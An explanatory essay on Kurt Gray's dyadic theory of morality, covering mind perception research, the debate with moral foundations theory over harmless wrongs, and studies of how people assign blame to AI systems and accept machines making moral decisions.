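# Kurt Gray's dyadic theory of morality and its implications for AI

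## What the theory says: an agent, a patient and perceived harm

The theory of dyadic morality is a psychological account of how people come to see an act as immoral. The social psychologist Kurt Gray developed it with Liane Young, Adam Waytz and Chelsea Schein, building on work he began as a doctoral student at Harvard in the 2000s. Schein and Gray introduce it with a sentence containing an invented verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers don't know what the man did, but they condemn him anyway. They are reacting to the pattern of the event, in which someone acts on purpose and someone vulnerable suffers. Gray and his collaborators argue that people have a mental template of this pattern, and that the more closely an act fits it, the more immoral it seems to them.

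The word "dyadic" refers to the pair in the template: a moral agent, whom people perceive as intentionally doing good or harm, and a moral patient, whom people perceive as able to be harmed or helped. The theory describes how people make moral judgments, so someone could accept all of it and still think that most people judge badly.

### Agency and experience

Each role requires a certain kind of mind, since an agent has to intend something and a patient has to feel something. People can't observe other minds directly, so they rely on impressions. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for ascribing mental capacities to another being or thing, whether or not it has them. Researchers had generally assumed that people do this on a single scale, from no mind to a full human one. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested that assumption with an online survey in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*.

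Their respondents judged 13 characters: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, themselves, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot. A respondent chose one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and went through all 78 pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of it. Six further surveys asked for personal judgments instead, such as which character the respondent liked more. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. The researchers then ran a principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together.

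The capacities fell into two clusters. The larger, which the researchers named experience, accounted for 88 percent of the variation and included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and six other capacities, most of them to do with feeling. The smaller, agency, accounted for 8 percent and included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated ordinary adults high in both. According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), they saw the infant as high in experience and low in agency, and God as high in agency and low in experience.

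The robot was Kismet, an early "sociable" machine. Gray and colleagues told respondents that it picks up social signals from sight and sound and responds with its gaze, face, posture and vocal babbles. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), respondents gave it moderate agency and next to no experience. The economics blog Econlib (2017) noted from the published chart that the robot ranked below the dead woman on experience. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, wrote of an "experience gap" between humans and machines. Kismet is very old by the field's standards, but *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) still reports that people see AI systems in much the same way, as having moderate agency and little experience.

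Two of the personal judgments connect these dimensions to morality. Respondents judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death, and which it would be more painful to harm. Across the 13 characters, the punishment judgments correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience, while the harm judgments correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived agency goes with responsibility and perceived experience with rights. Gray told the Harvard Gazette that courts hearing an insanity defense are weighing the defendant's agency, and that people who hesitate to end life support for a man in a vegetative state suspect that he still has feelings. Other judgments, such as liking a character or thinking it has a soul, correlated with both dimensions. The correlations rest on only 13 characters, and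 78 percent of the respondents were white and 70 percent Christian, so the direction of the results deserves more trust than their exact size.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) lists later studies that found one, two or three dimensions. Malle (2019) makes the most detailed case for three in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* Malle noticed that several capacities in the 2007 survey belonged about equally to both clusters. Consciousness, for example, had a loading of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. A loading measures how closely an item follows a cluster, with a maximum of 1. Malle widened the list to 28 capacities in a first study and 54 in a second, asked about humans, animals and robots, and kept finding three clusters. One of them, affect, covers pain, hunger and emotion and is more or less the old experience dimension.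 The other two divide agency into what Malle calls moral and mental regulation (holding values, deliberating, planning) and reality interaction (perceiving, remembering, learning, communicating).

The theory of dyadic morality can accommodate this, because it depends on people distinguishing minds that can feel from minds that can intend, which they also do in Malle's model. The patient's side of the template hardly changes. The agent's side needs more care, because a being could perceive, remember and communicate very well while seeming to have no grasp of right and wrong, and a single agency score would hide that difference. Measuring these abilities separately from moral understanding would help anyone using the theory to predict blame.

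### The claim of 2012

In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argued that people understand all moral transgressions, including seemingly victimless ones, as an intentional agent making a patient suffer. On this view, murder, cheating, disobedience and incest differ on the surface, but people see the same combination of intention and pain in each.

Part of their evidence came from people who perceive minds in unusual ways. If moral judgment depends on mind perception, people who are unusual in one should also be unusual in the other. In a survey of the general public, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about autistic traits ascribed less agency to adults, and in separate research, adults diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome assigned unusually heavy blame for accidental harm. People with higher psychopathy scores ascribed less experience to adults,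 children and animals. When experimenters used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region associated with thinking about minds, participants paid less attention to a wrongdoer's intentions and more to the outcome. These findings are good evidence that moral judgment draws on perceived minds, but they don't show that every moral judgment includes a suffering patient.

Other studies came closer to that question. When Gray and a colleague asked about 100 people to name a morally wrong act, 51 percent named murder, rape or some other intentional injury, 19 percent stealing, 10 percent cheating or lying and 7 percent adultery. In another study, the more strongly people condemned flag burning, the more painful they expected a cut finger or a stubbed toe to be, although they did not rate vinegar or sardines as any more disgusting. In a third, participants responded faster to the word "harmful" after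 seeing "unfair", "disloyal" or "impure" than to those words after seeing "harmful". Gray and colleagues took this as a sign that harm is the broader concept uniting the others. The first study shows that harm is the typical wrong, but not that it is essential to every wrong. The flag and word studies are more relevant, but they show associations between ideas, which people could form after judging an act to be wrong.

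Sixteen commentaries on the article followed, and some of the commentators thought the claim went beyond the data. In their reply, Gray and his co-authors tied the template to "prototypes or exemplar sets", as *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* notes. A prototype is an idealized typical case, and an exemplar set is a store of remembered cases. So by "essence" they meant what wrongdoing looks like in people's minds, not a strict definition. The original article had already compared the template to the ordinary idea of a dog, which has fur, a tail and a bark even though some dogs lack one of them. In 2018 Schein and Gray conceded that the theory's early claims had "outpaced the evidence", and they set out to close the gap with new experiments and a revised theory. Moral foundations theorists, who count harm as one of several separate moral concerns, reject the claim, in both versions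 of the theory, that all wrongs are perceived harms.

### Harm in the 2018 version

Much of the revision is a special definition of harm. In everyday English, a fall can harm a hiker. Schein and Gray use the word only when an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable patient. The hiker's fall has a victim but no agent, so people find it sad and blame nobody. A would-be murderer who misses intends damage but causes none, and people punish him less than one who succeeds.

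Harm in this sense is perceived, and people differ widely in what they perceive. They may see a person, a company, a government agency or a god as the agent. The patient may be a child, an animal, a future generation, the natural environment or an immortal soul, and the damage may be bodily, emotional or spiritual. Schein and Gray borrow an example from the anthropologist Richard Shweder. Among Brahmans in India, it is gravely wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. They believe that his vegetarian diet cleanses the dead man's pollution and that breaking it condemns his father's soul to suffer, while an observer without those beliefs would see no harm in the meal.

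Schein and Gray also describe harm as intuitive, meaning that people sense it quickly and without working it out. In a timed task, participants classed murder and rape as harmful after about 600 milliseconds, lying and prostitution after about 800, and gossip and disrespect after about 850. They answered questions about harm at least as fast as questions about immorality. These timings are evidence against the idea that people first judge an act immoral and later invent a victim to justify that judgment, but they cannot show which judgment causes the other.

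Harm comes in degrees, so condemnation should grow with the agency people see in the agent, the experience they see in the patient and the clarity of the causal link between them. A chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face scores high on all three. A one-year-old who squashes an ant scores low, since toddlers seem to have little agency and ants little experience. As for causation, people blame a drug company less for raising the price of an important drug through an intermediary than for raising it directly.

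Schein and Gray no longer explain moral condemnation by harm alone, but by a combination of norm violation, negative feeling and perceived harm. Giving a stranger a million dollars breaks a norm but upsets no one. Spitting into your own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but on their account it lacks the force of a moral offense because it has no victim. The ingredients overlap a good deal. Assault, for example, breaks a norm, upsets onlookers and harms someone.

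They also describe the link between harm and immorality as statistical, with exceptions they expect to be rare and unstable. This makes the theory easier to defend than the 2012 claim, but also harder to refute, since a single wrong without a perceived victim no longer disproves it. The useful test is now how well perceived harm predicts condemnation compared with disgust, weirdness or any other candidate.

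### Comparison, completion and the loop

Schein and Gray call the basic process of moral judgment "dyadic comparison." People compare an act with the template, and the closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. They think this is ordinary categorization, the same process by which people recognize a robin as a bird more readily than an ostrich.

The "gish" sentences come from experiments on this process. Under time pressure, participants read sentences that differed in whether John gished alone or gished Mary, whether he did it intentionally or by accident, and whether Mary cried or laughed. They condemned John more when the sentence included a second person, when he acted intentionally and when Mary cried. Because the verb is meaningless, participants could not have already learned a rule against gishing. The results are therefore some of the best evidence that signs of harm can cause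 condemnation rather than just accompany it. Experiments with nonsense verbs cannot show whether people can also condemn an act without any signs of harm.

*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, by researchers who study categorization, objects that the phrase "an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient" works like a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, even though decades of experiments show that people categorize differently in different contexts. Schein and Gray maintain that their template is fuzzy, which answers the charge that they are offering a strict definition. But it also leaves the theory somewhat vague about borderline acts, because nobody can say in advance how much resemblance to the template is enough.

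Dyadic completion runs in the opposite direction. Once an act seems wrong, or someone is suffering, people fill in whatever part of the template is missing. Often they supply a victim. After reading about acts such as desecrating a Bible, participants saw more suffering in pictures of children, though not more boredom. People can also supply a culprit, as in a medieval French case that Gray and colleagues recount, where people found a pig next to a dead child, put it on trial and hanged it. They can also see a weak causal link as stronger, as when they hold a driver more responsible for a crash because he was hurrying home to hide cocaine. Gray and colleagues also cite weaker evidence, a correlation across American states between poor health and strong belief in God, which they interpret as people looking for an agent behind their suffering. States differ in so many other ways that this correlation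 adds little to the experiments.

Comparison and completion reinforce each other in what Schein and Gray call the dyadic loop. An act that seems slightly harmful also seems slightly wrong, which makes it seem more harmful, and then more wrong. In their account, the two impressions adjust to each other more or less simultaneously. Smoking, one of their examples, was largely a matter of taste until people began to think about children breathing secondhand smoke, and then it quickly became a moral issue. The loop could also help explain polarization, because two groups that start with slightly different impressions of harm would drift apart.

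Research with seven-year-olds supports both halves of the cycle. Children who heard that an arbitrary act, such as covering one's head with sticks, was harmful judged it wrong, and still did three months later. Children who heard only that such an act was "just wrong" came to associate it with harm. Neither finding shows the cycle running for years across a whole society, which the explanation of polarization requires.

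### One act and two verdicts

Schein and Gray mention two turkey farmers whom the writer Jonathan Safran Foer interviewed. One runs a factory farm, where birds live in tiny cages and workers sear off their beaks and claws. He sees this as economics. The other runs a small farm of his own, sees his birds as having rich mental lives and abhors the thought of harming them. Suppose both men watch a worker sear the beak off a turkey.

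For the small farmer, the act breaks a norm about how to treat animals, and it upsets him. He sees a worker, or the company behind the worker, acting deliberately, and he sees the hot blade injure a bird that feels it. This closely matches the template, so he judges the act to be seriously wrong. Completion then makes him quicker to notice distress in the other birds, including those only standing still, and leads him to ask who else is to blame, perhaps the supermarket or its customers. He condemns the act more strongly with each new victim or culprit he sees.

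The factory farmer sees the same blade and the same deliberate movement. Searing is standard practice in his business, so it breaks no norm he recognizes, and he stopped reacting to it long ago. Most importantly, he perceives little capacity to suffer in the bird. This leaves the patient's place in the template empty, so he perceives hardly any harm and the loop never starts. His view of turkeys may also be convenient for him. In an experiment that Gray and colleagues describe, after researchers told some people to eat beef jerky, those people ascribed less mind to cows than people who had eaten cashews.

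If this account is right, the two men share a moral template but disagree about what turkeys feel. Telling the factory farmer that cruelty is wrong would not move him, since he already agrees. Evidence of what turkeys feel might, although Schein and Gray warn that impressions of harm are hard to change by argument. The men's verdicts alone cannot confirm the account, because the factory farmer might recognize the turkeys' pain and still think cheap meat is worth it. To find out, we would have to ask him how much he thinks turkeys feel.

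## Is every moral wrong a perceived harm? The dispute with moral foundations theory

The turkey farmers disagree about an act with an obvious possible victim. People also condemn acts that don't seem to hurt anyone, such as drinking urine or consensual sex between adult siblings. According to moral foundations theory, the best-known rival of the theory of dyadic morality, these acts are evidence that some wrongs have little to do with harm.

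Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues hold that evolution gave the human mind a "first draft" of morality, which each culture then edits. The draft contains at least five separate concerns, called foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each prepares people to react to a certain kind of event. Suffering and distress set off the harm foundation, while bodily fluids, taboo diets and taboo sex set off purity. These reactions come quickly, and people mostly reason afterwards to defend them. Haidt and his colleagues also use the foundations to explain politics, arguing that liberals care mainly about harm and fairness, whereas conservatives give similar weight to all five.

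Koleva and Haidt titled their commentary on the 2012 dyadic article *Let's Use Einstein's Safety Razor, Not Occam's Swiss Army Knife or Occam's Chainsaw*. Occam's razor is the advice to assume no more than an explanation needs. Einstein supposedly said that a theory should be as simple as possible but no simpler. A single template is simpler than five foundations, so the dispute is about whether it leaves something out.

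### Harmless wrongs

Haidt's best-known case is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation from college who decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, feel closer afterwards and decide not to do it again. Haidt and two colleagues wrote the story to be harmless and had an interviewer challenge anyone who condemned it. At the start 20 percent of participants thought the siblings' behavior was acceptable, and by the end 32 percent did. The others kept condemning it, often while admitting that they couldn't explain why, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Young and Saxe (2011) describe a similar pattern for purity violations in general. People often begin by naming a victim, but many still insist that the act is "simply wrong" after researchers assure them that nobody was harmed.

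Perhaps the participants didn't believe the assurance. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, point out that people find it hard to set aside what they know about the real world when they read fiction. A participant who kept mentioning harm after the interviewer had ruled it out would also have risked looking slow or rude. The researchers gave the story to 24 undergraduates and asked them to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. The students largely accepted that the siblings would keep their secret. But across the article's three studies, participants tended not to believe that the siblings' actions were harmless.

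In another study, the researchers maneuvered participants into showing all the usual signs of dumbfounding, which the participants later took back. After accounting for each participant's moral standards and beliefs about harm, the researchers estimated the rate of true dumbfounding at about zero. A class of 24 students is a very small sample, but it raises a serious problem for the original interviews, because an experimenter can't make participants see an act as harmless just by writing that it is.

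This result only partly supports the theory of dyadic morality. Royzman and colleagues argue that participants had reasons for condemning the siblings, but not that all of those reasons concerned harm. In their earlier research, participants mixed worries about emotional damage with remarks that sex with a relative is against the rules, or that the siblings were impulsive and irresponsible. Someone who condemns incest because it breaks a rule is not dumbfounded, but may not perceive a victim. A 2009 study by Royzman, Leeman and Baron supports the theory more directly. Perceived harm predicted condemnation of the siblings even when the researchers controlled for participants' sex, age, own siblings and sensitivity to disgust. Sensitivity to disgust was not significantly associated with condemnation.

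Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) tested whether people really see victims in such acts or only mention them as an excuse. If victims are excuses, people should need time to come up with them. But in one of the five experiments, participants who had to answer quickly were more inclined to see a victim in supposedly harmless wrongs than participants who had time to think. In other experiments, including the one with pictures of children described earlier, reading about such wrongs brought harm and suffering to mind. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a 2015 post on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray report that liberals and conservatives alike saw harm in acts such as masturbation and necrophilia.

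Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto replied on the same SPSP blog that they "like and accept" dyadic completion but deny that it reduces all of morality to harm. The design of the experiments supports them on this point. Participants read about a wrong and then perceived suffering, so the results show that condemnation can produce an impression of harm. To show that every condemnation begins with an impression of harm, researchers would have to find that perceiving harm leads people to condemn, in purity cases as well as in cases of injury.

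### Seven studies and a Volkswagen

Schein and Gray published seven studies in 2015 comparing liberals with conservatives. In one, participants read short descriptions of harmful, unfair, disobedient, disloyal and impure acts and rated how immoral each act was. Only 12 percent of the paper's analyses showed a statistically significant difference between the political groups, and those differences were small. Schein and Gray concluded that both groups use the same harm-based template but perceive harm in different things.

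Schein and Gray's main example is gay marriage. A liberal sees two people in love who can't marry, while a conservative who believes in hell may see two people who will burn there. After Schein and Gray made this argument in a newspaper, a Southern Baptist preacher wrote to thank them for recognizing that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. Schein and Gray call their position "harm pluralism", after the many kinds of harm that people perceive. They accuse moral foundations theorists of assuming that breaking sexual and religious taboos is harmless because liberal researchers see it that way.

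Haidt, Graham and Ditto compared the theory to a Volkswagen diesel, whose engine behaved differently during emissions tests, because the theory's claim became weaker when it was tested. In 2012 Gray and colleagues had written that people understand "all moral transgressions" as interpersonal harm. The 2015 studies tested whether harm is "central", meaning more important, more frequent or easier to bring to mind than other concerns. The critics already agreed with that, and Haidt had reported in 1993 that educated Westerners have a mostly harm-based morality. The critics are right on this point, because harm could come first among several concerns without the others being forms of it. They add that fairness repeatedly appeared in the studies as a separate concern, and that Schein and Gray did not seem to report this fully.

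They also complain that Schein and Gray treated moral foundations as modules in the strict sense of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, meaning mental systems that each handle one kind of input and are closed off from the rest of the mind. If foundations were modules of that sort, an act that struck people as both impure and harmful would be evidence against them. But Haidt and his colleagues meant something looser, that people are born ready to learn certain kinds of moral concern, which culture then develops. The complaint is fair, but if foundations can overlap and influence one another, a strong link between purity and harm no longer counts against them, and it becomes hard to say what evidence would.

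The sharpest criticism concerns the samples, which ranged from 79 to 111 people. Schein and Gray divided them into liberals and everyone else, so moderates counted as conservatives. The middle of a political scale also attracts libertarians and people with no interest in politics. The small samples and the grouping both make a real difference between liberals and conservatives harder to detect, and failing to find one in about 100 people is weak evidence that none exists. The seven studies therefore can't support the claim that the two groups' moral judgments are essentially alike. The finding that harm matters most to both groups is better supported, since the critics accept that judgments of harm are more common than judgments based on other foundations, at least in the West. They also admit their earlier writing sometimes gave the impression that all foundations matter equally.

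### Purity, weirdness and intent

If purity is a separate foundation, people might judge impure acts by different rules. The best-known evidence that they do concerns intent. In four experiments, Young and Saxe found that good intentions excuse harmful acts more than impure ones. Participants thought it much less wrong to poison a coworker's coffee by accident than on purpose, but only slightly less wrong to rinse one's mouth with urine by accident than on purpose. Other researchers have since found the same tendency in several small-scale societies. This finding fits poorly with dyadic theory, whose template for moral wrongs includes an intentional agent.

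Gray and Keeney (2015) attributed the apparent differences between harm and purity to the scenarios used to study them. They showed that typical purity scenarios are both weirder and less severe than typical harm scenarios, as the examples of urine and poison suggest. According to Schein and Gray, the differences in how people process harm and purity disappear when researchers use more natural scenarios. Gray and Keeney also found a correlation of 0.87 between judgments of harm and judgments of impurity, high enough to raise doubts about whether the two are separate. Graham replied in *Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment*, and moral foundations theorists keep a public list of studies that found differences between purity and harm.

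Better scenarios could help settle whether intent matters more for harmful acts than for impure ones. Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur (2020) wrote 14 pairs in which the harmful and the impure act both affected other people in the same setting. In one pair, someone leaving a full elevator either presses all the buttons or breaks wind. Among 237 participants, intent mattered somewhat more for the harmful acts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

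Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, suspected that 14 scenarios were too few. They calculated that a study with that design had at most a 25 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and that recruiting more people would hardly have raised that chance. They wrote 56 new scenarios, making 70 in all, and preregistered the study, committing to a plan before collecting data. They recruited 234 people and analyzed the answers of 226.

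Participants rated intentional acts an average of 2.14 points more wrong than accidental ones on a scale from 0 to 6. This gap was 0.49 points larger for harmful acts than for impure ones, a small effect of 0.27 standard deviations. Participants still found the impure acts weirder, but adjusting for weirdness left the effect almost unchanged at 0.26. Sweetman and McManus also found a significant difference in the 2020 data when they reanalyzed them with a statistical model better suited to rating scales.

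Gray and Keeney were therefore right that poorly matched scenarios had exaggerated the contrast, but it did not vanish as they expected. Sweetman and McManus conclude that their results rule out strict modules. The results fit loosely separate systems and a single system that gives intent more weight in some areas than in others equally well. Participants rated the impure acts as just as harmful as the harmful ones, as the theory of dyadic morality would predict. The amount of perceived harm therefore cannot explain why intent mattered less for the impure acts, and the theory needs an additional explanation for that difference, even if it is small.

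The same disagreement arises over genetically modified food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin reported that many American opponents of such food reject it absolutely, whatever its consequences, and that opposition is associated with disgust. In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), Gray and Schein replied that perceived harm predicted opposition better than disgust did in the same data. They said that risk judgments explained thirty times as much of the variation as disgust did, a figure that Scott and colleagues called false. More surveys of this kind are unlikely to settle the dispute, since the two sides can't agree on what this one found.

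### Who seems vulnerable

Haidt, Graham and Ditto also argued that even if liberals and conservatives share a template and differ only in where they see harm, that difference still has to be explained. They suspected that the theory of dyadic morality had only moved the problem.

In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, including Gray (2026), offer an explanation based on twelve studies. They propose that people differ in their "assumptions of vulnerability", meaning their beliefs about who is especially open to harm and mistreatment. They group possible victims into four clusters: the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Liberals tend to see some groups as vulnerable and others as more or less invulnerable. Conservatives play down differences between groups and see vulnerability as individual and more evenly spread. In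 a dispute about policing, for instance, a liberal might think first of a minority group at risk from the police, while a conservative might think that an officer is as easy to hurt as anyone else.

These assumptions predicted moral judgments, implicit attitudes and charitable behavior. They also accounted for the link between ideology and moral judgment, usually better than moral foundations did. Changing people's assumptions experimentally also changed their moral evaluations. This last result is the most valuable because it shows that perceived vulnerability influences judgment. Dyadic completion alone would produce a correlation between them even if moral judgments affected perceived harm and not the reverse.

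The studies are a much better answer to the critics than the 2015 samples, and they give researchers a way to measure how people differ in the harms they see. But some of the advantage over moral foundations may come from the questions themselves, because a question about how vulnerable immigrants are is closer to a question about how to treat immigrants than a general question about loyalty or purity is.

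Womick and colleagues also answer the critics' question only in part. Liberals and conservatives see different harms because they assume different vulnerabilities, but this doesn't explain where those assumptions come from. Family, religion and the news they follow are obvious candidates. A moral foundations theorist could add that people who care strongly about purity come to see sacred things as vulnerable. The experiments show that assumptions of vulnerability affect judgment, which is compatible with any of these origins.

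### What would count against the theory

The harder worry is that no evidence could refute the theory. If harm is whatever a person perceives as harm, an outside observer can't identify a harmless wrong. And if condemning an act makes it seem harmful, as in the dyadic loop, people will report harm in nearly everything they condemn, whatever their reason for condemning it.

*Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It* (Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman, 2023) states the claim in a testable form, as a prediction that anyone who judges an action immoral will also perceive harm. Psychologists often study impressions, so relying on what people perceive isn't a flaw in itself. This version also allows for a mixed result, in which some people condemn only what they find harmful and others also condemn actions they don't find harmful.

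One of their examples shows how such a test might go. In twentieth-century Spain, a member of a radical left party keeps his hat on while the Eucharist passes in a procession, and a believer condemns this as an affront to God and the Church. Schein and Gray could describe it as harm to God, the Church or the man's own soul, while moral foundations theorists could describe it as disrespect and a stain on something holy. If researchers ask the believer only "How harmful was this?", a high rating won't distinguish between the two accounts, because the believer may be using "harmful" to mean "very wrong". They would need to ask who was hurt and how. God is a puzzling victim, since respondents in the 2007 survey of minds thought God had little capacity to feel.

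A correlation between harm and condemnation is therefore a weak test, because both theories now predict one. Schein and Gray reject the idea that people intuitively see some wrongs as harmless, so the way to test them is to look for people who do. Researchers could ask participants about every kind of victim the theory allows, including souls, families and future generations, before asking whether the act is wrong. They could then pick out those who sincerely see no victim. If many of those people still condemned the act strongly, and did so again weeks later, that would be strong evidence against the theory, because Schein and Gray expect such cases to be rare and unstable.

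A stronger test would be to change perceived harm. Researchers could convince people that an impure act hurts no one, check that they believe it, and measure whether they condemn it less. If perceived harm fell but condemnation did not, perceived harm could not be sustaining the judgment. If people reliably recognized impure acts as wrong before they had any sense of harm, that would also suggest that completion is an afterthought, but the response times described earlier are evidence against this.

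Researchers should also test whether other impressions help predict condemnation after accounting for perceived harm. Some studies that measured several impressions together found that perceived injustice strongly predicted condemnation, and that impurity and disrespect for authority also contributed substantially. If studies found the same result using acts matched for severity and weirdness, that would be strong evidence against the claim that all wrongs are perceived harms, though harm could still be the most common reason people call something wrong.

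## Machines as wrongdoers: intention, blame and moral decisions

The argument over harmless wrongs was about whether there was a patient, or victim, and nobody questioned whether Julie and Mark had minds. When a machine causes harm, the question is whether there is an agent. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the victim is obvious, but people may not think the car meant to do anything, and the theory of dyadic morality ties blame to perceived intention.

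### What a machine would need

In *Holding Robots Responsible* (2019), Bigman, Waytz and colleagues, including Gray, list five factors they expect to make people hold a robot responsible for harm. The list applies Gray's ideas about perceived minds to machines.

Whether people hold a robot responsible depends partly on whether it seems aware of the situation. People don't hold a young child responsible for a shooting if the child has no idea what a gun does, and a robot would similarly have to seem to know that its action is harmful. Whether the action seems intentional also matters. Few people think a robot wants anything, but they accept that it can expect an action to have a certain result. The robot also has to seem free to have done otherwise. Predictable behavior weakens that impression, so Bigman and colleagues expect machines built on neural networks, whose workings even programmers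 struggle to understand, to seem freer and therefore more responsible. A humanlike face, body or voice should have a similar effect, because people see more mind in machines that resemble humans.

Bigman and colleagues include the remaining item, capacity for harm, because of dyadic completion, even though it doesn't describe the machine's mind. People who see damage look for a culprit, so a robot that does more damage should seem more intentional and therefore more responsible.

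### As responsible as a chimpanzee

Ali Ladak and his co-authors measured both perceived mind and responsibility in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. Their 975 participants matched the American population in age, sex and ethnicity. The survey covered 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a rock to an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a short description, and answered eight questions about each one on a scale from 0 to 100.

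Two questions measured agency (making plans and exercising self-control) and two measured experience (feeling pain and pleasure). Participants rated the entity as an agent by judging how wrong it would be for it to harm a person and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. They rated it as a patient by judging how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserves.

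Participants saw modest agency in the AI systems. Average scores ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. Every AI system scored above the inanimate objects and below an ant, although several were level with a chicken, which oddly scored lower than the ant. Participants saw hardly any experience in the AI systems. Jennie scored highest among them at 17, and ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from a rock's.

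The responsibility ratings were higher and more varied. A Roomba robot vacuum scored 23, about the same as a crab. ChatGPT was level with a cat. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, and only a corporation and an adult human scored clearly higher. Yet participants saw far more agency in the chimpanzee than in the car. Cicero, the AI system rated highest in agency, outscored only the Roomba and the chess program AlphaZero on responsibility.

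A regression analysis found only a loose connection between agency and responsibility. Among the AI systems, 10 extra points of agency went with about 3 extra points of responsibility, and 10 extra points of experience went with nearly as many. Together, agency and experience explained 11 percent of the variation in responsibility. The link between agency and punishment in the 2007 survey, which looks much stronger, is not directly comparable because it is based on each character's average scores, and averaging hides disagreement between individuals. The 2025 data allow a fairer comparison, and there perceived mind predicted moral concern much better than responsibility. When Ladak and colleagues included all 26 entities, perceived mind and the distinction between AI and non-AI explained 48 percent of the variation in moral concern but only 16 percent of the variation in responsibility.

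The questions may explain some of this, since neither agency question mentioned moral understanding, but it's hard to see why anyone would think a Tesla has more moral understanding than Cicero. Ladak and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking about how much damage each system could do. A car can kill people. The chatbots Replika and Wysa, which also scored high on responsibility, could badly hurt the people who use them for companionship and mental health support. A program that plays board games can't do much harm.

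This fits the last item on the 2019 list, but not the reason Bigman and colleagues gave for it. If harm made people see intention, participants should have rated the car as far more capable of planning and self-control than they did. Capacity for harm appears to raise responsibility more directly, which a theory that ties responsibility to perceived mind does not explain. Some participants may have been judging Tesla rather than the car, but a supplementary analysis suggested that this was not the main reason for the ratings.

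The AI systems scored low as moral patients. Moral concern for them ranged from 18 for the Roomba to 36 for Jennie, and all 14 ranked below an ant and a river. The four that scored highest were Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and the Tesla, all of which have physical bodies. Experience predicted concern for AI systems more than twice as strongly as agency did, which is consistent with the theory.

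### Who may make a moral decision

People also judge machines before any harm occurs, when they consider what to let them do. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies with participants from the United States and Canada. In most, participants read about a machine or a human making a serious decision, usually one of life and death, and rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for that machine or human to make it.

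Participants consistently preferred the human. They rated a computer program 2.8 and a human driver 4.3 for life-and-death decisions on the road, and a supercomputer 1.8 and a committee 3.4 for parole decisions. Another story described a child injured in a car accident who would be permanently paralyzed without an operation that carried a 5 percent risk of death. When the child died, the machine that chose to operate scored 1.9 and the doctor 2.8. When the operation succeeded, the machine scored 2.7 and the doctor 3.4. Fear that machines would get worse results therefore cannot fully explain the preference.

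Bigman and Gray also asked participants about the decision makers' minds. In the parole study, the computer scored somewhat lower than the committee on agency (2.7 against 3.9) and much lower on experience (1.2 against 3.7). These differences statistically accounted for much of the aversion, and in most of the studies both agency and experience contributed. This complicates the division in which agents need agency and patients need experience. People seem to want someone who can feel to make decisions about human lives. An additional experiment supports this. Participants found it about half a point more acceptable for a human officer to decide on a drone strike when he was described as having a high rather than a low capacity for feeling. A high capacity for thought made a similar difference.

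Making the machine seem able to feel did not work as well. Participants heard the medical computer say either in a flat voice that it had no emotions or in an expressive voice that it could feel. The expressive version raised its experience score only from 1.1 to 2.0, and people were not significantly more willing to let it decide. Bigman and Gray suspect that people also found a machine with feelings creepy.

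Evidence of skill had more effect, but only in a direct comparison. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent, 72 percent chose it. But when each participant read about only one decision maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference. The studies included only decisions with moral stakes, so they can't show whether the aversion is specific to morality.

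A later study that Gray co-wrote seems to point the other way. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, the New York Times's Ethicist columnist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The participants judged the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and no less nuanced.

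This result may reflect writing style as much as moral judgment. The Psychologist describes a similar study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, in which 286 people rated AI-written moral evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than human ones. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to writing style. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also urged readers to be skeptical of research on AI's ethical abilities.

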